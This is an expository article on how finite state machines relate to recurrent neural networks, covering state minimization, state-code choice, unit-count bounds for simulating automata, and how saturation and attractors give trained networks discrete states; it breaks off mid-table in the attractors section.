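# Discrete internal states in recurrent networks and AI agents

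## What a discrete internal state is

A discrete internal state is one of a limited number of conditions a system can be in. The current state sums up everything about past inputs that still matters for what the system does next. Engineers design digital circuits around such states, and neural networks that read a sequence one item at a time can come to behave as if they had them, without being designed to.

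The usual small example is a machine that reads zeros and ones and reports, after each symbol, whether the number of ones so far is odd. It needs two states, *even* and *odd*, and starts in *even*. A 1 moves it to the other state and a 0 leaves it where it is. It outputs 1 in *odd* and 0 in *even*. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1 it runs like this:

| Symbol read | State before | State after | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
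| 1 | even | odd | 1 |
| 0 | odd | odd | 1 |
| 1 | odd | even | 0 |
| 1 | even | odd | 1 |

After reading its input, the machine stores a single bit. It keeps neither the order of the symbols nor their number. The inputs 1, 1011 and 0000100 all leave it in the state *odd*, and it cannot later recover which one it read. Because it discards this information, two states are enough for an input of any length.

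A finite state machine has a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite set of inputs, a finite set of outputs and two rules. The *next-state function* gives the next state from the current state and the input, and the *output function* gives the output. *ReIGNN* (Dutta Chowdhury, Yang and Nuzzo, 2021), a paper on recovering a chip's design from its wiring, lists the same six items and matches the working parts to hardware. A register (a small memory) stores the current state, one block of logic gates computes the next state, another computes the output, and a clock signal triggers each update. For the parity machine, the next-state logic is one exclusive-or gate, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

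The output function comes in two forms. In the Moore form, named after Edward Moore, the output depends only on the state. In the Mealy form, which Mealy (1955) presented in *A Method for Synthesizing Sequential Circuits*, it depends on the state and the input that has just arrived. The number of states a task needs can depend on the form, so a state count is hard to interpret without knowing which form it refers to. Parity takes two states in either form, since a Mealy machine can output 1 whenever the stored parity and the incoming symbol differ. But a detector for two ones in a row, which outputs 1 when the current and previous symbols are both 1, needs two states in Mealy form and three in Moore form. The Mealy machine only has to store the last symbol. The Moore machine's state must also determine the output, so it needs a third state for "the last two symbols were ones".

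A recurrent neural network fits the same template. It carries a list of activation values, the *hidden vector* h, from one step to the next. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, write such a network in essence as

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t),  y_t = g(h_t)

where x_t is the input at step t and y_t the output. Here f does the work of the next-state function and g that of the output function. Since g takes only h_t, this is the Moore form; a network whose output layer also received x_t directly would be a Mealy machine. Activations that the network computes within a step and then throws away do not enter into it. Rabin and Scott (1959), in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, make the same simplification for machines in general: a device may pass through several conditions between two symbols, but only the last one before the next symbol matters.

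One can write a parity network by hand. Two units a and b are enough, with the common activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z):

a_t = ReLU(a_{t−1} + b_{t−1} − x_t)

b_t = ReLU(x_t − a_{t−1} − b_{t−1})

y_t = a_t + b_t

If the network starts at (0, 0) and receives the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, its hidden vector (a, b) becomes (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and then (0, 1). The outputs are 1, 1, 0, 1, which match the table. The network passes through three different vectors, although the task needs only two states.

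### When two histories leave a system in the same state

The standard definition of a state is based on input histories rather than activations. Two histories leave a system in the same state if every possible continuation produces the same outputs after both. The activation vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0) therefore count as one state if the histories that lead to them meet this condition, and as two if even one continuation produces different outputs.

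Two input histories can produce the same output and still leave a machine in different states. For example, a machine might output whether the number of ones so far is a multiple of three. It outputs "no" after both 1 and 11. After one more 1, the first history has two ones and the second has three, so the outputs differ. The machine must therefore have been in different states after 1 and 11.

Rabin and Scott set out the theory for machines that answer only yes or no, and credit its two central theorems to John Myhill and Anil Nerode. In Myhill's version, two histories are equivalent if replacing one with the other inside a longer input never changes the answer, whatever comes before or after. Nerode's version considers only what comes after, so it makes fewer distinctions. Nerode's classes matter here because their number equals the smallest number of states that any machine with the given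 behaviour can have. If there are infinitely many classes, no finite machine has that behaviour.

The classes can serve as the states of a machine. If two histories belong to the same class, appending the same symbol to both gives longer histories that also share a class, because any continuation that separated them would, with that symbol in front, have separated the originals. The class and the next symbol therefore determine the next class, which is all that a next-state function needs. The class also determines the output, because the empty continuation would separate two histories with different outputs. (The Mealy form leaves out the empty continuation, since an output there belongs to a move.) No machine with the same behavior can have fewer states, since two histories from different classes would then end in the same state and produce the same outputs under every continuation, but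 some continuation requires different outputs. The machine built from the classes is therefore the *minimal machine*, and it is unique except for the names of its states.

To find it from a larger machine, one merges states that no continuation can tell apart. The hand-written network gives a machine with three states, one for each vector that it reaches:

| Hidden vector | Output | Next, after 0 | Next, after 1 |
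|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The University of Cambridge course notes *Sequential Logic Simplification* give a procedure that first groups the states by output. It then splits any group whose members go to different groups on the same input, and repeats this until nothing changes. Here the first grouping puts (0, 0) on its own and (0, 1) with (1, 0). Both members of the pair go to (1, 0) on a 0 and to (0, 0) on a 1, so the pair doesn't split. The two are therefore one state, and the result is the parity machine of the opening example. In the multiples-of-three machine, the first grouping puts remainders 1 and 2 together, but a 1 takes remainder 1 to remainder 2 and remainder 2 to remainder 0, so the group splits and all three states remain separate.

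Whether the two vectors merge into one state depends on g as well as f. If the same network's output layer read only unit a, (0, 1) would give 0 and (1, 0) would give 1, so the vectors would be separate states even with the same recurrent weights. The number of states always depends on which outputs one chooses to consider.

Redundant states of this kind also occur when the weights are learned rather than written by hand. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a recurrent network with 100 units on parity and followed its hidden vectors from input to input. The machine they extracted had far more than two states, and Hopcroft's minimization algorithm reduced it to two.

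### State, hidden vector, code and belief

The hand-written network illustrates the difference between states, hidden vectors and state codes, which discussions of "internal state" tend to confuse. Its states are *even* and *odd*, which are classes of histories. Its hidden vector is a pair of numbers. Its *state code*, the assignment of activation patterns to states, gives *even* the pattern (0, 0) and *odd* two patterns: (0, 1) when the last symbol was a 1 and (1, 0) when it was a 0. Someone who recorded only unit b would find it on after some odd histories and off after others, and might well misread the code and wrongly conclude that the network does not track parity.

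The same states can have many codes. Swapping the two units changes every vector in which their values differ but doesn't change the machine. In hardware, the designer chooses the code. According to Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, a machine with N states needs N one-bit registers under a one-hot code, which gives each state its own bit, but only log₂ N, rounded up, under a binary code. The one-hot code allows many more bit patterns but, according to the University of Cambridge notes, adds no reachable states.

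An observer's internal state is also distinct from its *belief state*, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states of the process that generates the data. Suppose that zeros and ones are equally common, and that a faulty sensor flips each symbol with probability 0.1. After n readings, the probability that the parity of the readings matches the true parity is (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2, which is 0.9 after one reading, 0.82 after two and 0.756 after three. The outside world has only two states, but an observer that must output this probability exactly needs a new state for every n, without limit. An observer that only has to name the likelier parity needs just the two-state machine, because the probability always stays above one half. A system can therefore have more or fewer states than its surroundings. The observer may also be in *odd* while the true count is even.

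### What finite precision does and does not settle

Every recurrent network on a real computer is a finite state machine, because computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits. If the network has D units at k bits each, its hidden vector can take at most 2^(kD) values. These values are the machine's states, and each input symbol takes each state to exactly one next state. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) states this result as a proposition and calls it immediate. A network with 100 units at 32 bits each has at most 2^3200 states, a number with 964 digits.

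The argument is correct, but it is almost useless for describing a particular network, because it applies equally to a network that has learned parity perfectly, one that has learned nothing, and one with random weights. It counts the vectors the hardware could store, rather than identifying which vectors the network reaches and which of those differ in their consequences. At 32 bits per unit, the two-unit parity network could store 2^64 different vectors, about 18 billion billion, but it reaches only three from its starting point, and its behaviour distinguishes only two states.

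Rabin and Scott write that a real machine may have billions of internal states, but that for the theory it matters only that the number is finite. That is enough for proving what finite machines can and cannot do in principle, but the size of the number matters when checking a particular system. By one of their theorems, if two machines with r and s states behave differently, they do so on some input shorter than r × s symbols. Suppose we want to check whether a network behaves like the two-state parity machine. If the network is known to have at most three states, it is enough to try all 63 inputs of up to five symbols, counting the empty one. If we know only the general bound for 100 units, a guarantee requires trying every input of up to nearly 2^3201 symbols, which nobody could ever finish.

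The bound is useful for finding the least memory a task requires. If the minimal machine for a task has N states, a network that performs the task exactly needs kD to be at least log₂ N bits. Bergsträßer and colleagues use this to compare architectures. They construct tasks that a small transformer (the architecture behind most large language models) can perform, but whose smallest finite state machine is doubly exponential in the transformer's size. Any fixed-precision recurrent network for the same task must therefore be exponentially larger than the transformer. However, the bound doesn't show how a given network arranges the memory it has.

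A useful claim of discreteness has to add something that could turn out to be false. First, the states should be few, and their number should stop growing as the inputs get longer. Chip engineers already restrict which states they count. Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues separate the *state registers*, which hold the state of a chip's control logic, from the *data registers*, which are the rest of its memory. On the strict definition, a data register can also be part of the state, and a single 32-bit register could multiply the number of states by 2^32. The engineers leave data registers out because they want to describe the control logic. Similarly, a claim that a network has five states will often need to specify which part of the network's behaviour the count applies to.

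The states should also be well separated, meaning that hidden vectors for the same state lie much closer to each other than to vectors for another state. Strictly, only identical vectors guarantee identical futures. In practice, van Rossem and Saxe count two vectors as one state when they lie within some small distance of each other. This is a reasonable working rule, but it assumes that f does not enlarge tiny differences at every step, which it could in principle do.

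The hand-written network's states are not very stable. Write s for a + b. The two update rules together give s_t = |s_{t−1} − x_t|, so an error in s passes to the next step at full size. Suppose the network is in *odd*, with s = 1, and a long run of zeros arrives while rounding or noise takes 0.001 off s at each step. After 500 steps s is 0.5, halfway to *even*, and soon afterwards the rounded output is wrong. If f instead halved the existing error at each step before the new 0.001 was added, the error would never exceed 0.002, however long the input. More generally, if each step multiplies the old error by some λ below 1 and adds at most η, the total stays below η/(1 − λ), and the states remain distinct as long as this is less than half the gap between them. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a parity network on sequences of at most ten symbols and tested it on sequences of up to 10,000, where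 its test error still went to zero. This is evidence that the network's states are stable, which could not be inferred from the finite precision of its numbers.

A counter, by contrast, needs infinitely many states. Rabin and Scott give the example of accepting exactly those inputs that consist of some zeros, a single 1, and then the same number of zeros again. After n zeros, the continuation "1 and then n zeros" should be accepted, but after any other number of zeros it should be rejected. Each value of n therefore needs its own state, so no finite machine can do the task. This limit is hardly within reach at finite precision, since a machine with 2^3200 states must eventually reach the same state after two different numbers of zeros, but need not do so until the input has on the order of 2^3200 zeros.

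A more informative measure is how the number of states grows with the length of the input. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) defines a network's state complexity as the number of values its hidden vector can take after n symbols, when all the weights are scaled up without limit so that the smooth activation functions behave like switches. In a simple recurrent network with D units, every unit ends up at −1 or 1, so there are at most 2^D values however long the input is. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with a memory cell that gates can add to or erase, behaves differently. In the same limit, each cell follows the rule c_t = αc_{t−1} + β, where α is 0 or 1 and β is −1, 0 or 1. Each step can extend the range of possible values by one at either end, so the cell can act as a counter. After n symbols, a cell that began at zero may hold any whole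 number from −n to n, and the number of combinations that D cells allow grows without bound, like n^D.

Merrill notes that trained networks can find strategies that vanish in this limit, so the measure describes what an architecture tends towards but doesn't guarantee how any particular set of weights behaves. The measure also allows the number of bits to grow slowly with the length of the input, whereas real hardware fixes it. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 24 significant bits, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged. An LSTM cell that adds 1 per symbol will therefore count correctly up to that number and then stop increasing. The cell is a finite state machine throughout, with one state for every number it can reach, but it is still more useful to describe it as a counter over any input short enough to work on.

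## How the choice of state code changes the logic for next states and outputs

A state table specifies which state follows which, but not which bit string represents each state. Circuit designers call choosing these strings the *state assignment problem*. Any assignment gives a correct circuit as long as no two states share a string. However, one assignment may need far more gates than another, because the logic has to compute both the next string and the output from the current string. The same holds for a recurrent network, where weights take the place of gates.

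### A modulo-4 counter in three codes

A machine that counts ones modulo 4 has four states, the remainders 0, 1, 2 and 3. Reading a 1 moves it to the next remainder, or from 3 back to 0, and reading a 0 leaves it where it is. The table gives three codes for these states: ordinary binary, a Gray code (in which neighbouring remainders differ in one bit) and a one-hot code.

| Remainder | Binary (y1 y0) | Gray (y1 y0) | One-hot (s3 s2 s1 s0) |
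|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 00 | 0001 |
| 1 | 01 | 01 | 0010 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 0100 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 1000 |

Write x for the input and a prime for a bit's value after the update. In binary, the rules are

y0' = y0 XOR x

y1' = y1 XOR (y0 AND x)

The right-hand bit, y0, flips whenever a 1 arrives, regardless of the left-hand bit, y1. The left-hand bit flips when a 1 arrives and the right-hand bit is already 1, like a carry in ordinary addition.

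In the Gray code, the rules are

y0' = (x AND NOT y1) OR (NOT x AND y0)

y1' = (x AND y0) OR (NOT x AND y1)

When a 1 arrives, y1 takes the old value of y0, and y0 takes the opposite of y1's old value. Each bit's update therefore depends on the other bit.

In the one-hot code, all four bits follow the same rule,

s_i' = (x AND s_{i−1}) OR (NOT x AND s_i)

where the bit before s_0 is s_3. Each bit depends on itself, one neighbour and the input, however many states the counter has. A one-hot counter modulo 1,024 has 1,024 bits with this small rule. A binary one has only 10 bits, but the rule for the leftmost depends on all ten.

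If the machine must output whether the count is even, the binary code needs only one bit, because the output is NOT y0. With one-hot code, the output is s0 OR s2. In the Gray code, the even remainders are 00 and 11, so the output is the XNOR of the two bits, which is 1 when they agree.

A single linear threshold unit, which switches on when a fixed weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold θ, cannot compute XNOR. To be on for 00 and 11, it needs 0 > θ and w0 + w1 > θ, which together give w0 + w1 > 2θ. To be off for 01 and 10, it needs w0 ≤ θ and w1 ≤ θ, which give w0 + w1 ≤ 2θ. No weights satisfy both conditions. So if a network's output is the XNOR of two Gray-coded state bits, the state determines the output, but a single threshold unit cannot compute it from those bits.

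The ranking of the codes changes with the output. If the machine must output 1 when the remainder is 1 or 2, the Gray code already holds the answer in y0, while the binary code needs the XOR of its two bits, which no single threshold can compute. The one-hot code makes every yes-or-no output easy, because the output is just the OR of the bits for the "yes" states, but it needs one bit per state.

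There are 24 ways to assign four two-bit strings to four states. Many of these codes are equivalent, since swapping the two bits only reorders the wires and inverting a bit requires at most an extra inverter. Two orders and four patterns of inversion make 8 variants of each code, so only 24/8 = 3 codes are essentially different. Each bit splits the four remainders into two pairs. The three possible splits are even against odd, {0, 1} against {2, 3}, and {0, 3} against {1, 2}, and each two-bit code uses two of them.

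| Splits that the two bits store | Code for 0, 1, 2, 3 | Update rules |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1}/{2, 3} and even/odd | 00, 01, 10, 11 (binary) | y0 updates alone |
| {0, 1}/{2, 3} and {0, 3}/{1, 2} | 00, 01, 11, 10 (Gray) | each bit needs the other |
| {0, 3}/{1, 2} and even/odd | 00, 11, 10, 01 | y0 updates alone |

The code in the last row makes the circuit a binary counter that counts down. Its rules are y0' = y0 XOR x and y1' = y1 XOR (x AND NOT y0), so it needs one more inverter than ordinary binary.

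For eight states and three bits, the same calculation gives 8!/(3! × 2³) = 40,320/48 = 840 codes. For sixteen states and four bits it gives about 54 billion, counting only the shortest codes. A designer cannot try them all, and so needs some way to choose which splits of the states the bits should encode.

### Why some bits can update from few others

Hartmanis (1961), in *On the State Assignment Problem for Sequential Machines. I*, looked for codes in which each bit of the new state depends on as few bits of the old state as possible, because such codes generally give simpler circuits. His main tool is a partition of the states into blocks that has the *substitution property*, meaning that for any given input, all states in one block go to the same next block. If some bits of the code store only the block, they can therefore be updated from their own values and the input, without the other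 bits.

The even/odd split of the counter has this property, because a 1 makes both even remainders odd and both odd ones even, and a 0 leaves every remainder unchanged. The split {0, 1}/{2, 3} lacks it, because a 1 takes 0 to 1, in the same block, but takes 1 to 2, in the other block. The split {0, 3}/{1, 2} also lacks it, because a 1 takes 1 to 2 but 2 to 3. Even/odd is the counter's only partition with the property, apart from the two trivial ones that put all states in one block or each state in its own. When a machine has several such partitions that together identify the state, it can be split into parts that run side by side.

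The substitution property is too strict for some useful codes. For example, a machine can remember the last two symbols with one bit for the older symbol and one for the newer. At each step, the older bit takes the value of the newer bit, and the newer bit takes the input. This circuit needs very little logic, but the partition by the older symbol does not have the substitution property. Two states that agree on the older symbol can differ on the newer one, and then they disagree on the older symbol one step later.

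Stearns and Hartmanis therefore used two partitions at once in *On the State Assignment Problem for Sequential Machines II* (1961). An ordered pair (π, π') is a *partition pair* if the input and the block of π containing the current state determine the block of π' containing the next state. In the two-symbol machine, the partition by the newer symbol and the partition by the older symbol form such a pair. When π and π' are the same, the partition has the substitution property.

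Partition pairs give an exact test for whether a state bit can be updated without using some of the other bits. For a given bit, the test groups together all states that lead to the same next value of that bit for each input. The next value then depends only on the input and the present state's group, so a subset of the state bits is enough to compute it exactly when states in different groups always differ in at least one bit of that subset. Novanský's *Memory Elements and Partition Pairs in the Synthesis of Sequential Circuits* states this test as an inequality.

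The test shows that the Gray code's drawback is unavoidable for the counter. For the parity bit, the groups are {0, 2} and {1, 3}, so the bit's current value is enough to update it. For the bit that marks remainders 2 and 3, the next values from states 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0, 1, 1 if a 0 arrives and 0, 1, 1, 0 if a 1 arrives. No two states agree in both lists, so there are four groups and the update needs the full state. The bit that marks remainders 1 and 2 also gives four groups. In any two-bit code for this machine, only a parity bit can update alone, and the Gray code has no parity bit.

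According to Novanský, many machines have no useful partition with the substitution property, and even where one exists, it may not give the greatest reduction for all bits together. The partitions that suit the separate bits must also jointly identify the state without using more bits than necessary, which adds a complicated set of conditions. The number of dependencies only approximates the amount of logic needed, because a function of three bits may take one gate or several.

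### How much the code changes the size of real circuits

Li and Dubrova (2013), in *Embedding of Deterministic Test Data for In-Field Testing*, design a small circuit that steps through a fixed sequence of test patterns stored on a chip. An earlier algorithm gave the circuit as few state bits as possible, and each next-state function could depend on all of them. Their algorithm adds bits that index the current step and computes every next-state bit from the index alone. For a 20-bit sequence that the circuit emits two bits at a time, their solution uses four index bits and two output bits, and three of the six update rules only copy another bit.

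On random sequences of about a million bits, the longer code with fewer dependencies gave circuits that were 63.28% smaller on average. The gate count fell by about 20% (from 303,307 to 243,734) when every bit was specified, and by 93% (from 78,323 to 5,167) when 99% of the bits could take either value. Li and Dubrova attribute the reduction to the fact that the circuit for a random function nearly doubles in size with each additional variable. They also note that one-hot circuits are often smaller in total than circuits with the fewest state bits. Their machines take no input, so an index can always update independently of the other state bits. Machines that respond to inputs may have no such independent part.

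Current design tools use structure from the specification to choose state codes. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) describes a program that takes requirements in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "every request is eventually granted", and builds a controller that meets them. Each state of the controller has a label that lists what remains to be satisfied. The program assigns a bit to each formula in these labels and sets it to 1 in the states whose labels contain that formula. It then removes bits one by one as long as all states keep different codes.

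Their example is the requirement "φ, and at some point a", where φ does not involve a. The states form two copies of the machine for φ, one for before a and one for after. A single bit records which copy the machine is in, and updating it only requires checking whether a has arrived. The before/after split is thus a partition with the substitution property, and the program gets it from the wording of the requirement rather than by searching through the states.

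SemML 2.0 builds up to four circuits and keeps the smallest. The circuits differ in whether redundant states are merged first and whether states are encoded with the formula-based code or plain binary numbers. Křetínský and colleagues include the unmerged versions because merging can destroy the regularities that the formula-based code exploits, so the machine with the fewest states does not always give the smallest circuit.

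They write that the right state code can make circuits orders of magnitude smaller, but they did not measure its effect separately. Their quality score gives 2 points to the smallest circuit that any of the four compared tools found, and 1 point to a circuit ten times as large. The average score rose from 1.38 with the old version of the program to 1.82 with the new one, which means, very roughly, that circuits shrank to a little over a third of their former size. The new version also merges states and simplifies the logic better, so it is unknown how much of that gain comes from the code.

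### How many units a network needs to run a machine

In a simple recurrent network with threshold units, each unit compares one weighted sum with a threshold at each step. A single unit of this kind cannot compute any of the counter's update rules in any of the three codes. The one-hot rule fails for much the same reason as XNOR. A unit that copies its neighbour's value when the input is 1 and keeps its own when the input is 0 would need weights that satisfy contradictory inequalities.

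Marvin Minsky's construction from the 1960s avoids the problem with a larger code, which has one unit for each pair of a state and the symbol that arrived last. For the counter this makes eight units. Write u(i, 1) for the unit that means "remainder i, and the last symbol was 1", and u(i, 0) for its counterpart. The rules are

u(i, 1) turns on if x + u(i−1, 0) + u(i−1, 1) ≥ 2

u(i, 0) turns on if u(i, 0) + u(i, 1) − x ≥ 1

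The sum in the first line reaches 2 only if a 1 arrives while the machine is in the previous state. The second line requires a 0 to arrive while the machine is in state i. Every state now has two activation patterns, one for each possible last symbol. The hand-written parity network with two ReLU units had two patterns for *odd* for the same reason.

This uses many more units than storage requires, since about log₂ m on-off units could store m states. The relevant bound for running the machine comes from its next-state table. In *Bounds on the complexity of recurrent neural network implementations*, Horne and Hush count at least (2m)^m different minimal machines with m states and binary inputs and outputs. A network design that can implement any of them therefore needs at least m log₂(2m) bits in its weights and connections to specify which one.

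The number of threshold units needed to simulate an m-state machine depends on how many different functions each unit can compute. A unit with N inputs can compute at most about 2^(N²) functions, however finely its weights are set. It can therefore represent about N² bits, and N units can represent about N³. Specifying an m-state machine takes about m log m bits. *Efficient Simulation of Finite Automata by Neural Nets* (Alon, Dewdney and Ott, 1991) uses this counting argument to show that, for large m, some machines need at least a constant times (m log m)^(1/3) units. If the weights must come from a fixed finite set, each unit represents only about N bits, and the bound rises to √(m log m). If each unit can read from only two others, it represents about log N bits, and the number of units must grow in proportion to m.

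Alon and colleagues also gave a construction with O(m^(3/4)) units for any machine. According to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), Piotr Indyk proved in 1995 that for binary inputs some machines need Ω(√m) units, and found a construction that matches this bound. It uses a four-hot code, in which four units are on for each state. Such a code can be short. For example, if each state has four coordinates with 32 possible values each, 4 × 32 = 128 units can represent 32⁴, or 1,048,576, states. The rest of the network implements the machine's transition table.

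Horne and Hush studied networks that may pass through several layers of units between one state and the next. They encoded the m states in the fewest possible units, log₂ m rounded up, and asked how many units the logic needs.

| Construction | Restriction on the network | Enough for every m-state machine | Needed for some machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky | small whole-number weights | O(m) | |
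| Alon and colleagues | none | O(m^(3/4)) | Ω((m log m)^(1/3)) |
| Indyk | none | O(√m) | Ω(√m) |
| Horne and Hush | none | O(√m) | Ω(√m) |
| Horne and Hush | weights of −1 or 1 | O(√(m log m)) | Ω(√(m log m)) |
| Horne and Hush | two inputs per unit | O(m) | Ω(m) |

All rows assume binary inputs. Horne and Hush's lower bounds also assume that the state is encoded in the fewest possible units, and they left open whether a sparser code could do better. Restricting the weights to −1 or 1 multiplies the bound by √(log m), which is only 8 for a machine with 18 billion billion states.

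Twenty units can store the state of a machine with 2^20 (about a million) states. But computing an arbitrary next-state table takes about 1,000 units if weights and connections are unrestricted, and about a million if each unit has two inputs, ignoring constant factors. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (2023) makes the more general point that the 2^N patterns of N units cannot usually serve as 2^N states.

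The output function can further increase the number of hidden units needed. A recurrent language model scores each possible next symbol with a weighted sum of its hidden units plus a constant, then turns the scores into probabilities. The matrix of scores for all states therefore has a rank at most one greater than the number of hidden units. If the states require sufficiently varied probabilities, the number of hidden units may have to grow linearly with the number of states, even if the next-state logic is simple. The lower bound in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* depends on this rank condition and weakens when the required probabilities have a simpler structure.

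All these lower bounds are for the worst case, where the machine's table has no pattern to exploit. Many machines that people care about need much less logic. A binary counter modulo 2^20 needs 20 state bits and a couple of gates for each. Svete, Chan and Cotterell (2024), in *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs*, give the example of an n-gram model, which predicts the next symbol from the previous n − 1. With an alphabet of 32 symbols and a memory of ten symbols, such a model has 32^10 states, about a million billion. Its state fits in 50 bits, five per symbol, and the next-state logic only has to shift the stored symbols by one place and insert the new one.

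### Does a binary code give exponential compression?

Dhayalkar (2025), in *Neural Networks as Universal Finite-State Machines*, claims that threshold units allow "exponential compression" of a state machine compared with a one-hot code. For a machine with m states, the code does shrink from m bits to log₂ m, but whether the network that runs the machine also shrinks depends on the next-state logic.

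The proof for the binary code relies on the next-state function having finitely many inputs, one for each pair of a state and a symbol. One can therefore tabulate the function and build a threshold circuit for each output bit. The proof does not specify the size of the hidden layer. Dhayalkar's corresponding proof for the one-hot code uses one hidden unit for each pair. A binary network that implements its table in the same way needs the same number of hidden units.

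With 2^20 states and two input symbols, the table has 2,097,152 rows. The one-hot network has that many hidden units and 1,048,576 state units, about 3.15 million in total. The binary network has the same number of hidden units but only 20 state units, about 2.10 million in total. The binary code is over 50,000 times shorter, but its network is only a third smaller. Indyk, and separately Horne and Hush, found constructions that reduce the number of units to the order of √m for m states, but their lower bounds rule out anything close to log m for arbitrary machines.

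In another approach, Dhayalkar's network first computes the one-hot vector and then compresses it to about log m dimensions by projection, so it still does the large computation.

The experiments fit this reading. Dhayalkar trained small networks on every possible transition of machines with various numbers of states. With one-hot codes, the networks reached 100% accuracy at every size tested, up to eight states. With binary codes and two symbols, accuracy was 100% for two and four states, 97.8% for eight, 92.0% for sixteen and 93.2% for thirty-two. A network with the right weights could do better, so these results show that the shorter code made the function harder to learn at these sizes. The networks did not even have to generalise, since they were trained on every transition, and a machine that feeds each state back into the next step needs every transition to be right.

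### A bounded stack in few units

For matched pairs of brackets, both the states and the logic fit into few units. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, consider strings of well-nested brackets of k types, with at most d open at once. They chose this task because human sentences also nest clauses, but rarely more than three deep.

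To continue such a string correctly, a network must track which brackets are open and the order in which they were opened. This list is a stack. Each opening bracket is added to the top, and each closing bracket must match the top one, which is then removed. Each possible stack is a state, so k bracket types and a maximum depth of d give 1 + k + k² + … + k^d states. With 100,000 bracket types, about the size of a large vocabulary, and a depth of 3, that is about 10^15 states. Hewitt and colleagues calculate that a general-purpose construction with k^(d+1) units would need 10^20 units.

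Their own constructions give each position in the stack its own group of units. If each group uses a one-hot code for the bracket type, a simple recurrent network needs 2dk units and an LSTM needs dk, which is 300,000 for the LSTM in the example. If each group uses a binary code, the simple network needs 6d⌈log₂ k⌉ − 2d units and the LSTM needs 3d⌈log₂ k⌉ − d, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In the example, the simple network then needs 300 units and the LSTM needs 150.

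The small numbers are possible because the update is local. When a bracket opens, the content of each position moves down by one and the new bracket enters at the top. When a bracket closes, everything moves up by one. The next content of a position therefore depends only on the input and the positions directly above and below it. This is the reduced dependence that Hartmanis looked for in circuits. The output function is also simple, since it depends only on the type of the top bracket, which determines the allowed closing bracket, and on whether the stack is empty or full.

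A simple recurrent network needs more memory than an LSTM because of the choice between moving up and moving down. It applies the same weight matrix whatever the input, and no single threshold unit can select between two sources. An LSTM can select between them with its gates, and Hewitt and colleagues show that it therefore needs only half as much memory.

No other method could use far fewer units. A network needs a different state for each of the k^d full stacks, so with p bits per unit it needs at least d log₂ k / p units, whatever its update rule. In the example, the minimum at one bit per unit is 50 units, a third of what the LSTM construction uses.

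Svete and colleagues found that the compression does not depend on nesting. They generalise the construction to other machines with a bounded stack, including n-gram models, which push each new symbol onto the stack and drop the oldest from the bottom. But they prove that a bounded stack with an arbitrary update rule can reproduce any finite state machine, including those that meet Indyk's lower bound. The stack still fits into the same few bits, but the logic that updates it may need exponentially more units.

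Hewitt and colleagues set the weights in their constructions by hand. In a preliminary experiment, they also trained LSTMs of roughly the predicted sizes on sample bracket strings, and these networks extrapolated well for a range of bracket types and depths.

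## How trained recurrent networks come to hold discrete states

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a network's weights in small steps. The network is normally a continuous function, so a small change in one hidden vector makes only a small change in the next. Nothing in this procedure requires a limited number of states, and some networks fit their training sequences with hidden vectors spread over a continuous range. If a network has discrete states, something must have gathered its hidden vectors into groups and kept them there.

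### Saturation

The activation function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Its curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. Raising the input from 3 to 3.1 raises the output by only about 0.001, while the same change near zero raises it by almost 0.1. A unit is *saturated* when it is on the flat part of the curve, where its output is close to −1 or 1. Large weights produce large weighted sums, which saturate most units. If all k units are saturated, the hidden vector lies near one of the 2^k corners of a k-dimensional cube. In Merrill's limit, where the weights grow ever larger, the vector lies exactly on a corner.

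Trained weights are finite, however, and some networks in Merrill's own experiments did not behave this way. He trained networks with two hidden units on strings of n a's, then n b's, then a c, with n up to 1,000, and tested them with n between 2,000 and 2,200. A network must count to predict the c, but two saturated units have only four combined states. The simple recurrent network still reached 100% accuracy, so it must have stored the count in intermediate values. When Merrill added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the hidden vector at each step, the simple recurrent network's accuracy fell to 49.9%. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a gated network whose hidden values also stay between −1 and 1, fell from 99.9% to 53.9%. The LSTM stayed at 99.9% because its cells can store counts as values a whole unit apart.

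Noise during training can also cause saturation. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) trained networks of 20 tanh units to recognise nine sets of strings and to add numbers digit by digit. At each step they added random noise to each unit's weighted sum, in proportion to the unit's previous activation. This noise changes a unit's output much less when the unit is saturated than when it is on the steep part of tanh, so training drives the units that the task needs towards −1 or 1. A penalty on large weights pulls the remaining units towards zero, where the noise also shrinks because it is proportional to the activation.

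In one of these networks, which had to reject strings with an odd run of b's after an odd run of a's, only four of the 20 units remained active. The hidden vectors formed eight compact clusters. For a given symbol, all vectors in one cluster moved to the same next cluster, and merging equivalent clusters left the five states of the minimal machine. A network that added numbers in base 4 had six active units, and its hidden vectors formed 14 clusters. A Moore machine for this task needs eight states, one for each combination of the last output digit and the carry. Only one of the six active units had connections back into the recurrent layer, so that unit presumably stored the carry, which is the only information that addition needs from earlier steps. The other units could pass the digit to the output layer.

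### Attractors

Saturation restricts the hidden vector at a single moment. For a state to survive a long input, small errors must also die out from one step to the next. A single unit without input can show both this and the opposite:

h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1})

The unit has three fixed points, values that the rule leaves unchanged: 0.9575, 0 and −0.9575. The table shows a unit that starts 0.1 below the upper fixed point and another that starts 0.01 above the middle one.

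| Step | Distance from 0.9575 | Distance from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000 | 0.0100 |
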